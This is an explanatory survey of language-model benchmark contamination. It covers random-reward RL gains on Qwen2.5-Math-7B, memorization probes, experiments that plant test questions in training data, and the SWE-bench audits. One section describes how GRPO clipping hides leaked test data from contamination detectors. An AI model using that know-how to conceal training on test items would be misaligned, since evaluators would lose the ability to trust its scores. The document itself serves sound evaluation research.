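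One of Wu and colleagues' examples is hard to explain unless the model had memorized the question. When they gave the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", it completed the original question, which asks how many such n make $2^{24}$ a perfect nth power, and answered 7. The answer is correct because n must divide 24, and 24 has seven divisors above 1. Nothing in the opening words hints at $2^{24}$. Llama, given the same words, wrote and answered a different question.

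Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions when given only the first 60% of each, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, Qwen's rate was 2% and Llama's was 1%.

These results show that the model had memorized much of MATH-500 and some of AIME 2024, but not how much of the gain from random rewards came from memory. A model may have memorized a question without its solution, or may be able to solve it without relying on memory. Shao and colleagues noted that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when they change the numbers in familiar questions, which it couldn't do by recalling answers alone. But it stops using code when they retell the same question as a different story, so this useful habit seems to depend on familiar wording.

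### Training on new arithmetic

To separate memory from ability, Wu and colleagues needed problems that no model could have seen. They wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions of up to 20 steps from whole numbers between 0 and 100, and from fractions, squares and cubes of them. They called the result RandomCalculation. One five-step example is

$$45^2-\frac{94}{6}\Big/\Big(\frac{76}{4}\Big/\frac{19}{5}-35^3\Big)+81^2\approx 8586.000365$$

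A model almost never gets every decimal place right, so a reward of 1 or 0 would have taught it very little. Wu and colleagues gave partial credit instead. If the model answers a and the true value is b, the reward is

$$r=1-0.5\min(|a-b|,1)-0.5\min\Big(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},1\Big)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An answer of 8586 to the example earns 0.9998, and an answer of 8600 earns about 0.5.

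Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions and tested it on 300 others, once with five-step problems and once with ten-step problems. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and passed the untrained model's best result in 16 attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. Inverted rewards, which favor worse answers, quickly ruined its performance. They concluded that memorized questions, not strong mathematical ability, explain the gains on MATH-500.

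The experiment shows that random rewards don't help this model with every kind of mathematics. But it doesn't establish why, because the arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. On a competition problem, the model has to choose a method, such as writing code, and a better choice can raise its score. An arithmetic expression already specifies the steps, so the difficulty is in carrying them out without error. Reinforcing the method the model already uses most would therefore probably help much less on arithmetic, even if memorization played no part in the MATH-500 gains.

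Wu and colleagues also found that the words of correct answers typically had high probabilities on MATH-500, and clipping tends to strengthen high probabilities. On the ten-step problems, a typical probability was about 0.5, where clipping has little net effect. High probabilities can come from memorization or from easy questions, and difficulty does seem to matter. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on old AIME problems instead of DeepScaleR's easier mixture, the model's score fluctuated with little improvement.

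Shao and colleagues' AIME results are a closer comparison because the 2024 and 2025 exams differ mainly in date. Random rewards raised scores by 10.2 points on the 2024 exam, but the gain mostly disappeared on the 2025 exam. This supports the memory explanation, although 10.2 points is only about three questions. The gains of LIMR and Oat-Zero also disappeared on AIME 2025, so the pattern is not limited to random rewards.

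The evidence from Llama models is also ambiguous. Chen and colleagues used random rewards and no clipping to train a version of Llama 3.1 8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before training broke down. They argue from this that contamination can't explain such gains, but they also describe the Llama base model and its teacher as contaminated on MATH-500. The experiment shows that the effect isn't limited to Qwen, but it doesn't show that the effect occurs on questions the model has never seen.

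### Looking for recall inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They compared the original model with versions trained with rewards for wrong answers, using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. On MATH-500, training lowered perplexity on the answers but raised it on the full text, including the question. The same training raised both in Llama. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that the Qwen model had learned a shortcut from the question to a stored answer.

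Yan and colleagues then tried to find the shortcut. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each with its own parameters. They took questions that the model answered incorrectly before training and correctly after it, which they treated as leaked, and restored the original parameters in a few layers at a time. Restoring layers 18 to 20 reduced accuracy on these questions from 98% to 86% on MATH-500, and from 88% to 72% on Minerva. Restoring layers 21 and 22 reduced accuracy less, by 6 points on MATH-500 and 10 on Minerva. Accuracy barely changed on questions that the model had answered correctly all along.

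Treating every newly solved question as leaked is a weak point. In the same experiment, the original model already got 78% of the "leaked" MATH-500 questions right, even though these were supposed to be questions it had failed. It had probably missed many of them once by chance or because of a formatting error. Yan and colleagues also count Minerva as contaminated because scores on it rose so much, but in Wu and colleagues' test the model could complete only one of Minerva's 272 questions when given the first 60% of the text.

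In a later, more selective experiment, Yan and colleagues trained a detector to recognize signs of recall in layer 19, and weakened 50 units in that layer whenever the detector responded strongly. It responded to 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had newly solved, and with the intervention the model got 19 of the 128 wrong again. The detector responded to none of the 30 AIME 2025 questions or the 100 LiveMathBench questions, so those scores stayed the same.

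This is good evidence that part of the MATH-500 gain depended on something the model doesn't use for new questions. The experiment can't show how large that part was. The 19 questions are 15% of the newly solved ones, but recall may also depend on layers the intervention didn't change.

Accuracy also rose slightly on LiveMathBench, the clean test. It improved on the same questions whether the rewards had been correct, wrong or random, so Yan and colleagues attribute the gain to better formatting or to abilities the model already had. The study was meant to demonstrate memorization, but spurious rewards seem to have helped a little even on questions the model could not have memorized.

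### Starting scores that were too low

A third group, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, questioned the size of the gains. They examined seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and compared the scores each paper reported for models before reinforcement learning with scores from the models' developers and from standardized tests. In most cases the papers' scores were much lower. Some models scored lower after training than the original models did when properly tested.

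Shao and colleagues reported a starting score of 49.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, while Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3%. Measured from the higher score, the gain from random rewards falls from 21 points to about 6.5, and the gain from correct rewards falls from 29 points to about 14.

Shao and colleagues' own tests show how much the starting score depends on the prompt:

| Prompt | Score before training | Answers that the grader could read |
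|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default instructions | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| The words "Math Problem" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues' prompt | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| Prompt from SimpleRL-Zoo, another training project | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| Meaningless Latin placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

The placeholder text raised the score by 19.4 points without any training, almost as much as random rewards did. Shao and colleagues note that randomly chosen text doesn't always have this effect. But the result shows that the model could already solve many questions that it got wrong with the default prompt.

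Some of the failures were just unreadable answers. If the model had been right as often in its unreadable answers as in its readable ones, the default prompt would have scored 49.4/0.789, or about 63%. That is 13 points higher, close to the 13.8 points the format reward added. Formatting doesn't explain everything, though, because the prompt with the most readable answers didn't get the highest score.

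Wu and colleagues found that another cause was the chat template, the fixed markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. The base versions of Qwen2.5 had not been trained on these markers, and adding them sharply lowered the models' scores. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning on MATH-500 only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the score it could reach without the template. Wu and colleagues see this as a sign of memorization, but an unfamiliar format could also lower the score of a model that had never seen the questions, and training could then restore it.

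This critique assumes that a better prompt would raise the score before training more than the score after it, and so shrink the gain. Shao and colleagues' experiments suggest that it does. They repeated the training with different prompts, and with three of them the models reached similar final scores despite starting up to 14 points apart, so training added less when the starting score was higher.

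Low starting scores don't fully explain the gains either, since they don't explain how random rewards could teach a model to format its answers. And OLMo 2 7B started at only 9%, so it presumably had plenty of formatting to fix, but random rewards didn't help it.

### How the explanations fit together

The three explanations mostly explain different things. Clipping may explain how random rewards can push a model in a consistent direction. The model's score may have risen because it drew on questions it had already memorized or on its existing habit of writing code. The critique of starting scores explains why the rise looked so large.

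Wu and colleagues use the clipping argument to explain how random rewards bring out memorized answers. Clipping favors likely words, whether they belong to a remembered solution, a Python program or a boxed answer. One possible combined account is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could already answer many MATH-500 questions correctly, partly from skill and partly from memory, but the default prompt hid much of this ability until training with random rewards brought it out. On AIME 2025, the model would have had much less to bring out, because it had no memorized answers and could solve few of the questions.

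The papers disagree about how much each cause contributes to the gains and about the role of clipping. Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to memorization rather than the habit of writing code. Shao and colleagues' experiments with prompts show that code matters too, at least on MATH-500. Chen and colleagues' runs without clipping suggest that the gains have another source, which nobody has clearly identified.

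Later work supports the idea that the model's earlier training decides the outcome. *Mirage or Method?* reports that results like these depend on whether the base model already does well on the task, as measured by pass@k. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compared two versions of OLMo 2 7B, saved just before and just after it started training on a more selective, task-focused mixture of text. The two versions responded differently to the same attempts and the same random rewards, although only 5 billion tokens of training separated them, out of almost 4 trillion. The task-focused text could have supplied either good habits or leaked questions, so this result is compatible with both explanations. In October 2026, the review *Checking the Checkers* still called the question open, noting that the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

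A more decisive experiment would train a model with random rewards, starting from its best prompt, and test it on a few hundred new competition problems about as hard as those in MATH-500. It would need several runs for each reward, since a single run with random rewards can raise or lower the model's score.

The version of *Spurious Rewards* presented at a 2026 conference recommends using spurious rewards as a control. A team testing a new training method would also train the same model with random rewards and report both results. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, which was 7.7 points more than random rewards did.

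## Late 2025 to 2026: experiments that put test questions into training

The most direct way to measure how many points leaked test questions add to a score is to train two models the same way, include the questions in only one model's training data, and compare their scores. Yang, Chiang and colleagues did this for fine-tuning in 2023. Newer experiments also track the effect of the added questions through later stages of training, including reinforcement learning.

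### How many copies it takes

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained dozens of small models, with 34 million to 344 million parameters, from scratch. They mixed between 1 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 MATH test problems and their solutions into ordinary web text. With 10 copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as models that had never seen the test. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to near the maximum.

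A hundred copies is a very large amount of contamination. The MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens (word fragments), so 100 copies make up about 2% of the largest model's training text and about a fifth of the smallest's. The models learned only the exact problems. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell to almost zero.

Recall also suffered when the models chose their words more randomly. Raising the temperature from 0, where a model always picks the most likely word, to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. One wrong word can take a model off a memorized solution, and long solutions offer more chances for this. Suppose a model reproduces each token of a solution with probability 0.99. It will get through 100 tokens 37% of the time, but through 400 tokens only

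$$0.99^{400}\approx0.018$$

or 2% of the time. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens per problem, usually at a temperature well above 0, so they are unlikely to be reciting whole solutions. They could still remember a final answer or a key step, which takes only a few tokens.

Multiple-choice tests need far fewer copies, because the model only has to prefer one short answer to a few others. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, planted questions from seven such benchmarks in the training data of models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters. They kept 10,000 questions out for comparison:

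| Copies of each question | 124 million parameters | 1.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 52.1% |
| 4 | 48.1% | 67.6% |
| 12 | 56.9% | 82.3% |
| 32 | 80.7% | 91.9% |
| 144 | 96.5% | 95.4% |

Four copies raised the small model's score by 6 points and the large model's by almost 16. Both models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the "Chinchilla" ratio, which a 2022 study found makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing.

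### How models forget leaked questions

Bordt and colleagues also make the best case that leaks matter less than many researchers fear. With 12 copies of each question in its training data, the 124-million-parameter model gained 18 points when it trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of text, but the gain was too small to detect at 15 times the Chinchilla amount. Most developers now train well past the Chinchilla amount, and Meta reportedly trained Llama 3 70B on more than ten times that much text.

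To measure forgetting, they put the questions in one early part of training and then continued with fresh text. After five times the Chinchilla amount of fresh text, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on ones it had never seen. They found a similar effect in the open model OLMo-7B. Training it on four copies of each of four benchmarks raised its scores by 17 points on average. Ordinary training for 13% of the remaining schedule then removed 87% of that gain, leaving about 2 points.

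One cause is weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. The share of an old update that survives from step $t_1$ to step $t_2$ is

$$w=\prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2}(1-\gamma_i\lambda)$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the learning rate (the size of the changes at step i) and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, each step removes 0.003% of the old update. After 100,000 steps, only about 5% is left. In the experiments, models forgot questions even faster than this formula predicts. Bordt and colleagues used it to estimate that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. This is a rough guide, because early data can also affect what a model learns later.

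The argument is convincing for a question that appears a few times in a huge collection of web text, but it doesn't cover reinforcement learning on repeated problems. Bordt and colleagues studied only pre-training and only exact copies. Forgetting also depended on new text. When they trained the model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens after the leak, its advantage on leaked questions stopped shrinking before it reached zero. Reinforcement learning on competition problems is more like this repeated training, since a model often makes many passes through the same few thousand problems.

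Reinforcement learning also comes at the end of training, when few steps remain for the model to forget earlier data. At the rate in the example above, 156 more steps would remove less than half a percent of an earlier update. Even during pre-training, forgetting is evidently not always complete, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B could still finish more than half of the MATH-500 questions word for word.

### Post-training brings leaked questions back

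A model can retain information from leaked questions even when its score no longer shows it. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, demonstrated this with four small models: Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion. For each model, they did the following:

1. They made two copies and continued the pre-training of both on 25 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. For one copy, they scattered five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test questions through the first 2 billion tokens.
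2. They trained both copies further, either by fine-tuning on worked solutions or by GRPO. This stage used the benchmarks' separate training questions, so it included no test questions.
3. They compared the two copies on the leaked tests and on two related tests that had not leaked.

The contaminated model's score jumped soon after it saw the test questions, but by the end of the 25 billion tokens it had fallen back to about the clean model's level. After fine-tuning or GRPO, the contaminated model was ahead again, by more than 2 points in nearly every comparison and by at most 4.

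Kocyigit and Yildirim conclude that the clean training had hidden the leaked information without erasing it. They don't identify the mechanism, but practice on similar questions may lead the model to use whatever it learned from the leaked ones.

Fine-tuning gave the contaminated models an advantage only on the leaked tests, GSM8K and MBPP. GRPO usually gave them a smaller advantage on those tests, but it also put them ahead on GSMPlus and HumanEval, which had not leaked. Kocyigit and Yildirim suggest that GRPO turned part of the leaked material into a more general skill. If so, some of the higher score after GRPO reflects real ability.

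The evidence for a general skill is weaker in mathematics than in programming. GSMPlus consists of altered GSM8K questions, so a model that remembers the originals could do better on it without being better at arithmetic in general. HumanEval is a better check because its problems were not made from MBPP's. But the planted questions used the same prompt as the tests, so the contaminated models may just have been more familiar with the format.

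All these differences are small. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, and for a model that solves about half of them, the paper's formula gives a margin of almost 4 points either way on each comparison. That margin doesn't include variation between training runs, so the gap's return in nearly every model is better evidence than its size in any one model.

### Why detectors fail after reinforcement learning

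*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* examines leaks that happen later, during fine-tuning. The researchers used two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and six benchmarks, including AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and Minerva. They leaked half of each benchmark's questions, along with solutions written by a stronger reasoning model, and then trained the models briefly by GRPO on other questions. The table shows the average score on the six benchmarks:

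| Model and training | No leak | Leak in fine-tuning | Inflation in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, fine-tuning only | 38.41% | 47.23% | 8.82 |
| Qwen, fine-tuning then GRPO | 40.53% | 45.55% | 5.02 |
| Llama, fine-tuning only | 33.25% | 40.68% | 7.43 |
| Llama, fine-tuning then GRPO | 35.37% | 41.68% | 6.31 |

Most of the inflation remained after GRPO. The paper reports 7.14 points of remaining inflation for Qwen, but that is the difference between the contaminated model after GRPO and a clean model that had no GRPO. When both models have had GRPO, the difference is 5.02 points.

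In another experiment, the test questions leaked only into the GRPO stage. The models attempted them and received rewards, but never saw a written solution. Compared with GRPO on clean questions, this lowered Qwen's average by 0.8 points and raised Llama's by 2.2. Rewards on test questions therefore seem to inflate scores much less than written solutions do, at least in a short training run. Developers often train for far longer, so the result doesn't show that test questions in reinforcement learning data are harmless.

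The researchers then tried ten methods for telling leaked questions from clean ones. They scored each method by how often it rates a random leaked question as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 50%. One simple method, called Loss, uses the probability the model assigns to the words of its own answers, which tends to be higher for questions it has trained on. Loss scored 75% before GRPO, 61% after a short period of GRPO on clean questions, and little better than guessing after 156 steps. The best method, which also requires access to data similar to the model's training data, fell from 89% to 80% after the short period.

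The cause seems to be clipping, which limits how much GRPO can reinforce unusual words in correct solutions. The paper argues that correct solutions to questions the model has not seen contain more of these words, so training on those questions mostly reinforces the model's more typical solutions. The model becomes almost as confident on the unseen questions as on the leaked ones, and the Loss method can no longer distinguish between them.

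The mathematical argument for this relies on simplifying assumptions, including that the model trains on the benchmark questions themselves. But the researchers also tested it directly by removing clipping from GRPO, and the Loss method's accuracy then fell by 2 points instead of 14. A second algorithm also hid the leak with clipping and barely affected detection without it. More fine-tuning on clean data did not hide the leak, so extra training alone can't explain why detection failed.

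In the paper's second scenario, the leak is the last step in training a model that can already reason well. The researchers fine-tuned four such models on the leaked questions with full written solutions:

| Model | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 student, Llama 8B | 48.4% | 60.1% | 11.8 |
| R1 student, Qwen 7B | 54.4% | 57.1% | 2.7 |
| R1 student, Qwen 14B | 59.8% | 69.2% | 9.4 |
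| OpenThinker3, 7B | 42.5% | 47.3% | 4.8 |

Almost every detection method did little better than guessing on these models, even without GRPO afterwards. The questions in each benchmark are so similar that training on half of them also made the models more confident on the other half, which left little difference for a confidence-based detector to find.

A clean result from one of these detectors is therefore very weak evidence that a modern reasoning model wasn't trained on the test questions. Searching the training data for runs of words that match the questions avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the model's confidence, but usually only the developer can do it.

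### Leaks in different words

Schaeffer and colleagues' tiny models could not use a memorized solution once the problem was reworded, but larger models can. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) tested this with 2,048 new programming tasks. Each task lists four possible values, and an arbitrary private list determines which is correct, so a model that hasn't seen the answer can only guess. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, so for every task one version had seen the answer and the other had not.

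The versions trained on the answer scored 3 to 7 points higher for Mistral 7B and 4 to 11 points higher for Gemma 4 31B. The advantage was almost the same on reworded tasks. It was still 3 to 6 points when Singh also changed the structure of the data or the programming interface.

The experiment clearly shows that a leak can raise scores on reworded questions, but the size of the gains is a poor guide to real benchmarks. Guessing gives 25%, so a model with perfect recall would have gained 75 points. Each answer appeared 64 times in training. When testing the models, Singh reduced the effect of that training and, in one case, used a temperature of 1.8, and other settings would have given different gains. The experiment also involved no reinforcement learning.

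Spiesberger and colleagues call the presence of semantic duplicates in training data "soft contamination". They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of its pre-training data, and found duplicates of 100% of MBPP problems and 76% of Codeforces problems. Easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have a duplicate. The Codeforces figure is probably too low, because they searched so little of the pre-training data and the language model that judged the matches missed some duplicates. Together, all the published filters they tried would have caught 11% of the Codeforces duplicates and less than 1% of the MBPP duplicates.

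They also found exact copies of test questions in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The training problems included at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark on which Olmo's developers report scores. The developers have since fixed the error. It was found only because they publish their data, so similar errors could easily go unnoticed in closed models. Some developers now check for matches in meaning as well as wording. For example, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) uses both checks to compare 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, including AIME and MATH-500.

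To see what the duplicates do, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or rewritten versions of half of a benchmark's questions, with solutions by a Claude model. They then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. The table shows the change in points, using the best-performing kind of rewritten puzzle for MuSR and simple paraphrases for ZebraLogic:

| Benchmark | Trained on | Leaked half | Other half | Related benchmark |
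|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | +21.5 | +21.9 | +1.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic duplicates | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

Only the results from training on exact copies of MBPP look mainly like memorization, because scores rose a lot on the leaked half and hardly at all on the other. On MuSR, both halves gained equally, so the model must have learned how to solve that kind of puzzle rather than memorized particular answers. Spiesberger and colleagues call this "shallow generalization" because the gain didn't carry over to a related benchmark of detective stories. That result is weak evidence that the skill was narrow, since Olmo scored barely above guessing on the detective stories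 before and after training. Training on the MBPP duplicates also raised HumanEval scores by almost 12 points, which suggests that it taught some general programming.

It is also unclear whether the MuSR gains required duplicates. Training on non-duplicates barely changed the score, but they were not very similar to MuSR because Olmo's data contained no puzzles of that kind. A better comparison would use newly written puzzles of the same type. If those helped just as much, the gain would come from ordinary practice.

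In a further experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues tried to use a realistic rate of duplication. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem. They therefore put four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR questions into a set of 10,000 fine-tuning examples, and trained three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters for ten passes. On the other 125 MuSR questions, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained only on clean examples.

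However, the amount of duplicate data in the experiment is realistic only for some benchmarks. MBPP's programs are so basic that duplicates are bound to be common. Olmo's data contained no duplicates for MuSR, yet MuSR-style puzzles made up 5% of the examples in the experiment. Olmo showed no gain after five passes, and part of the difference after ten arose because the clean model had got worse. Competition problems probably fall between MBPP and MuSR, since new ones often reuse old ideas but rarely need exactly the same solution.

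### Training on the test task

The MuSR result is close to what Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025). By this they mean any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training, such as adding multiple-choice questions to the pre-training data. They consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) is stricter and counts training on examples from the test's distribution as "domain-level contamination".

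To measure how much such training distorts comparisons, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. They divided them into models from before and after November 2023, around the time when developers began to describe adding test-like material to pre-training. To allow for differences in computing, they fitted the formula

$$A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r$$

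where A is the model's accuracy, C is the computing used in pre-training, $c_e$ is the point at which models start to beat guessing, and r is the score from guessing. $\alpha$ is the rate at which accuracy rises with computing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same computing. It came to 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

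Then they gave every model the same preparation before testing it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, whose lead fell to half a point on both tests, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the newer models' apparent lead therefore seems to have come from practice on the task.

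The researchers also tested the remedy on models they had prepared themselves. They fine-tuned older models on the task data, and these scored about 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than older models without the fine-tuning. After they trained both groups on the same data, the difference shrank to 0.6 points.

A third experiment suggests that memorized questions were not the main reason for the newer models' lead on MMLU. On ARC, a science test, and HellaSwag, a common-sense test, newer models had almost no advantage when the evaluator checked which answer the model gave the highest probability. When the researchers presented the same questions in MMLU's format, with all the options listed, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Since only the format had changed, the newer models must have been better at handling it.

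Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the remedy to altitude training. Runners used to high altitude had an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, and afterward the organizers let everyone train at altitude rather than banning it.

The remedy is harder to apply to competition benchmarks. An evaluator would have to train every model on the same past problems before testing it on a new AIME. This would be expensive for large models, and outsiders usually can't do it with closed ones. The scores would also measure how well a model can perform after extra training, while many users want to know its current ability.

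Equal practice also doesn't remove the effect of leaked questions, and may even expose it. Kocyigit and Yildirim gave a clean and a contaminated model the same training on GSM8K's practice questions. The two models scored almost the same before this training, but the contaminated one scored higher afterwards. A fair comparison therefore needs new test questions as well as equal practice.

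## June 2025 to late 2026: what models remember of SWE-bench, and how OpenAI dropped two coding benchmarks

Almost everything needed to pass a SWE-bench task, including the human fix and the hidden tests, has been on GitHub for years. In 2025, researchers began to test how much of this material models remember. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because models had memorized some of it. Five months later it dropped SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement, because many of its tests were faulty.

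### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

A programmer with a bug report normally has to search the code to find the bug. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) asked ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic to give the path of a file that needed changing without seeing the code. The models got only the project's name and the text of the issue. An answer was correct if it exactly matched the path of a file in the human fix. The projects in SWE-bench Verified have about 760 Python files on average, so a random guess would almost never be right.

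| Source of the issues | Issues | Correct answers, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 60% to 76% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 200 | 57% to 71% |
| Newer issues from the same 12 projects | 217 | 50% to 68% |
| Seven other popular projects | 245 | at most 53% |

OpenAI's o3 reached 76%. Between 21% and 27% of the issues in these sets included the path in their text, but the pattern was the same without those issues.

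In a second test, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the human fix had changed, showed the models the issue and the rest of the file, and asked for the missing functions. They measured what share of the five-token runs in each answer also appeared in the real code. The highest share for any model was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 28.7% on other SWE-bench tasks, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects, and 13.9% on the outside projects.

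In a third test, the models received only the lines just before each change and had to continue the code. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed piece exactly in 31.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. This test had no comparison with other projects. Also, some fixes change only a line or two, which a good programmer might write the same way without having seen them.

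Liang and colleagues conclude that the models remember particular SWE-bench tasks and are unusually familiar with the benchmark's 12 projects. These two kinds of memory affect the meaning of a score differently, because a model that knows Django well is more useful to someone who works on Django, while remembering one particular fix doesn't help with the next bug.

### What else could explain the gap

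In December 2025, a second group ran a similar test on two Claude models. Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2026), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, compared SWE-bench Verified with recent tasks from SWE-rebench and with 500 issues from BeetleBox, a collection of bugs from many projects. They asked for the files that needed changing, first with the issue text alone and then with a list of all the project's files. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were:

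| Source of the issues | At least one correct file, issue only | At least one, with file list | Every correct file, issue only | Every file, with file list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 83.6% | 65% | 76% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 34.9% | 87.2% | 17.4% | 43.1% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 34% | 74% | 12% | 28% |
| BeetleBox | 43% | 68.6% | 12.2% | 21% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues emphasize that the models found every correct file several times as often on SWE-bench Verified as on the other sets. But finding every file is much harder when a fix changes several. On BeetleBox, the model found at least one correct file for 43% of issues and every file for only 12%. On SWE-bench Verified, the two figures are close, so most of its fixes probably change a single file. If finding one correct file is enough, the model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified is less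 than twice its rate on BeetleBox, instead of more than five times.

The file list also made a large difference. With it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better on the January 2025 issues than on SWE-bench Verified, although the paper describes the SWE-bench results as always significantly better. This small gap could easily be due to chance, since there were only 109 January issues. But the model can't have memorized the fixes for those issues, which are newer than its training data. It mostly lacked the names of the files. The list helped much less on SWE-bench Verified, where the model seems to have known many of the names already.

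The models' ability to name the faulty file therefore seems to show mainly that they know how these 12 projects are laid out. For example, one Django issue reports that "UsernameValidator" accepts a username that ends in a line break. The faulty file is django/contrib/auth/validators.py, which an experienced Django programmer might well guess without having seen the issue.

The projects' fame alone can't explain the gap. Liang and colleagues' outside projects included NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, and BeetleBox's included Ansible and Apache Airflow, all very widely used. But equally famous projects can differ in how easy it is to guess the right file from a bug report. OpenAI's screeners had also removed unclear issues from SWE-bench Verified, which may be why models did a little better on it than on the rest of SWE-bench. The ten models did better on the same sets, but this doesn't rule out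 a difference in difficulty, because they were all tested on the same issues.

A model could score well on the function test by remembering the old function without having seen the fix, because a fix usually changes only a few lines and the rest may have been public for years beforehand. The overlap fell by almost half on newer issues from the same projects, which makes the test look like better evidence that models remember particular fixes. But the overlap could also have fallen because newer functions have had less time to spread through training data.

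There is also direct evidence that some tasks leaked. A 2025 study cited by Prathifkumar and colleagues searched the training data of StarCoder, an open coding model, and found 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified in it. That is far more than the one task in 500 that Xu and colleagues found in a web crawl.

JetBrains, which makes programming tools, reports an experiment that helps separate the two kinds of memory. Its researchers trained models on exact benchmark tasks. The models improved dramatically on those tasks, but often not on slightly different tasks in the same codebase. Remembering a task can therefore raise a model's score without making it better at working on the project.

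None of these tests measures how many points memory adds to a SWE-bench score. In the real benchmark, a model can search the whole codebase, so a memorized path to the right file may save it only a few steps.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tests, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

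OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82:

- About 49 had "narrow" tests that accept only one way of writing the solution. One issue asks pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to include type hints in its diagrams. The hidden tests import a new function called get_annotation, a name that the issue never mentions. A correct solution with a differently named function fails.
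- About 26 had "wide" tests that check for things the issue doesn't ask for. One SymPy task describes a missing solution in a function for modular equations. The original pull request fixed two other problems with the same function, and the hidden tests cover all three.
- About 7 had other faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to these hard tasks. As a share of the whole benchmark, the flawed tasks come to

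$$\frac{82}{500}=16.4\%$$

If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best models in early 2026 were already close to that.

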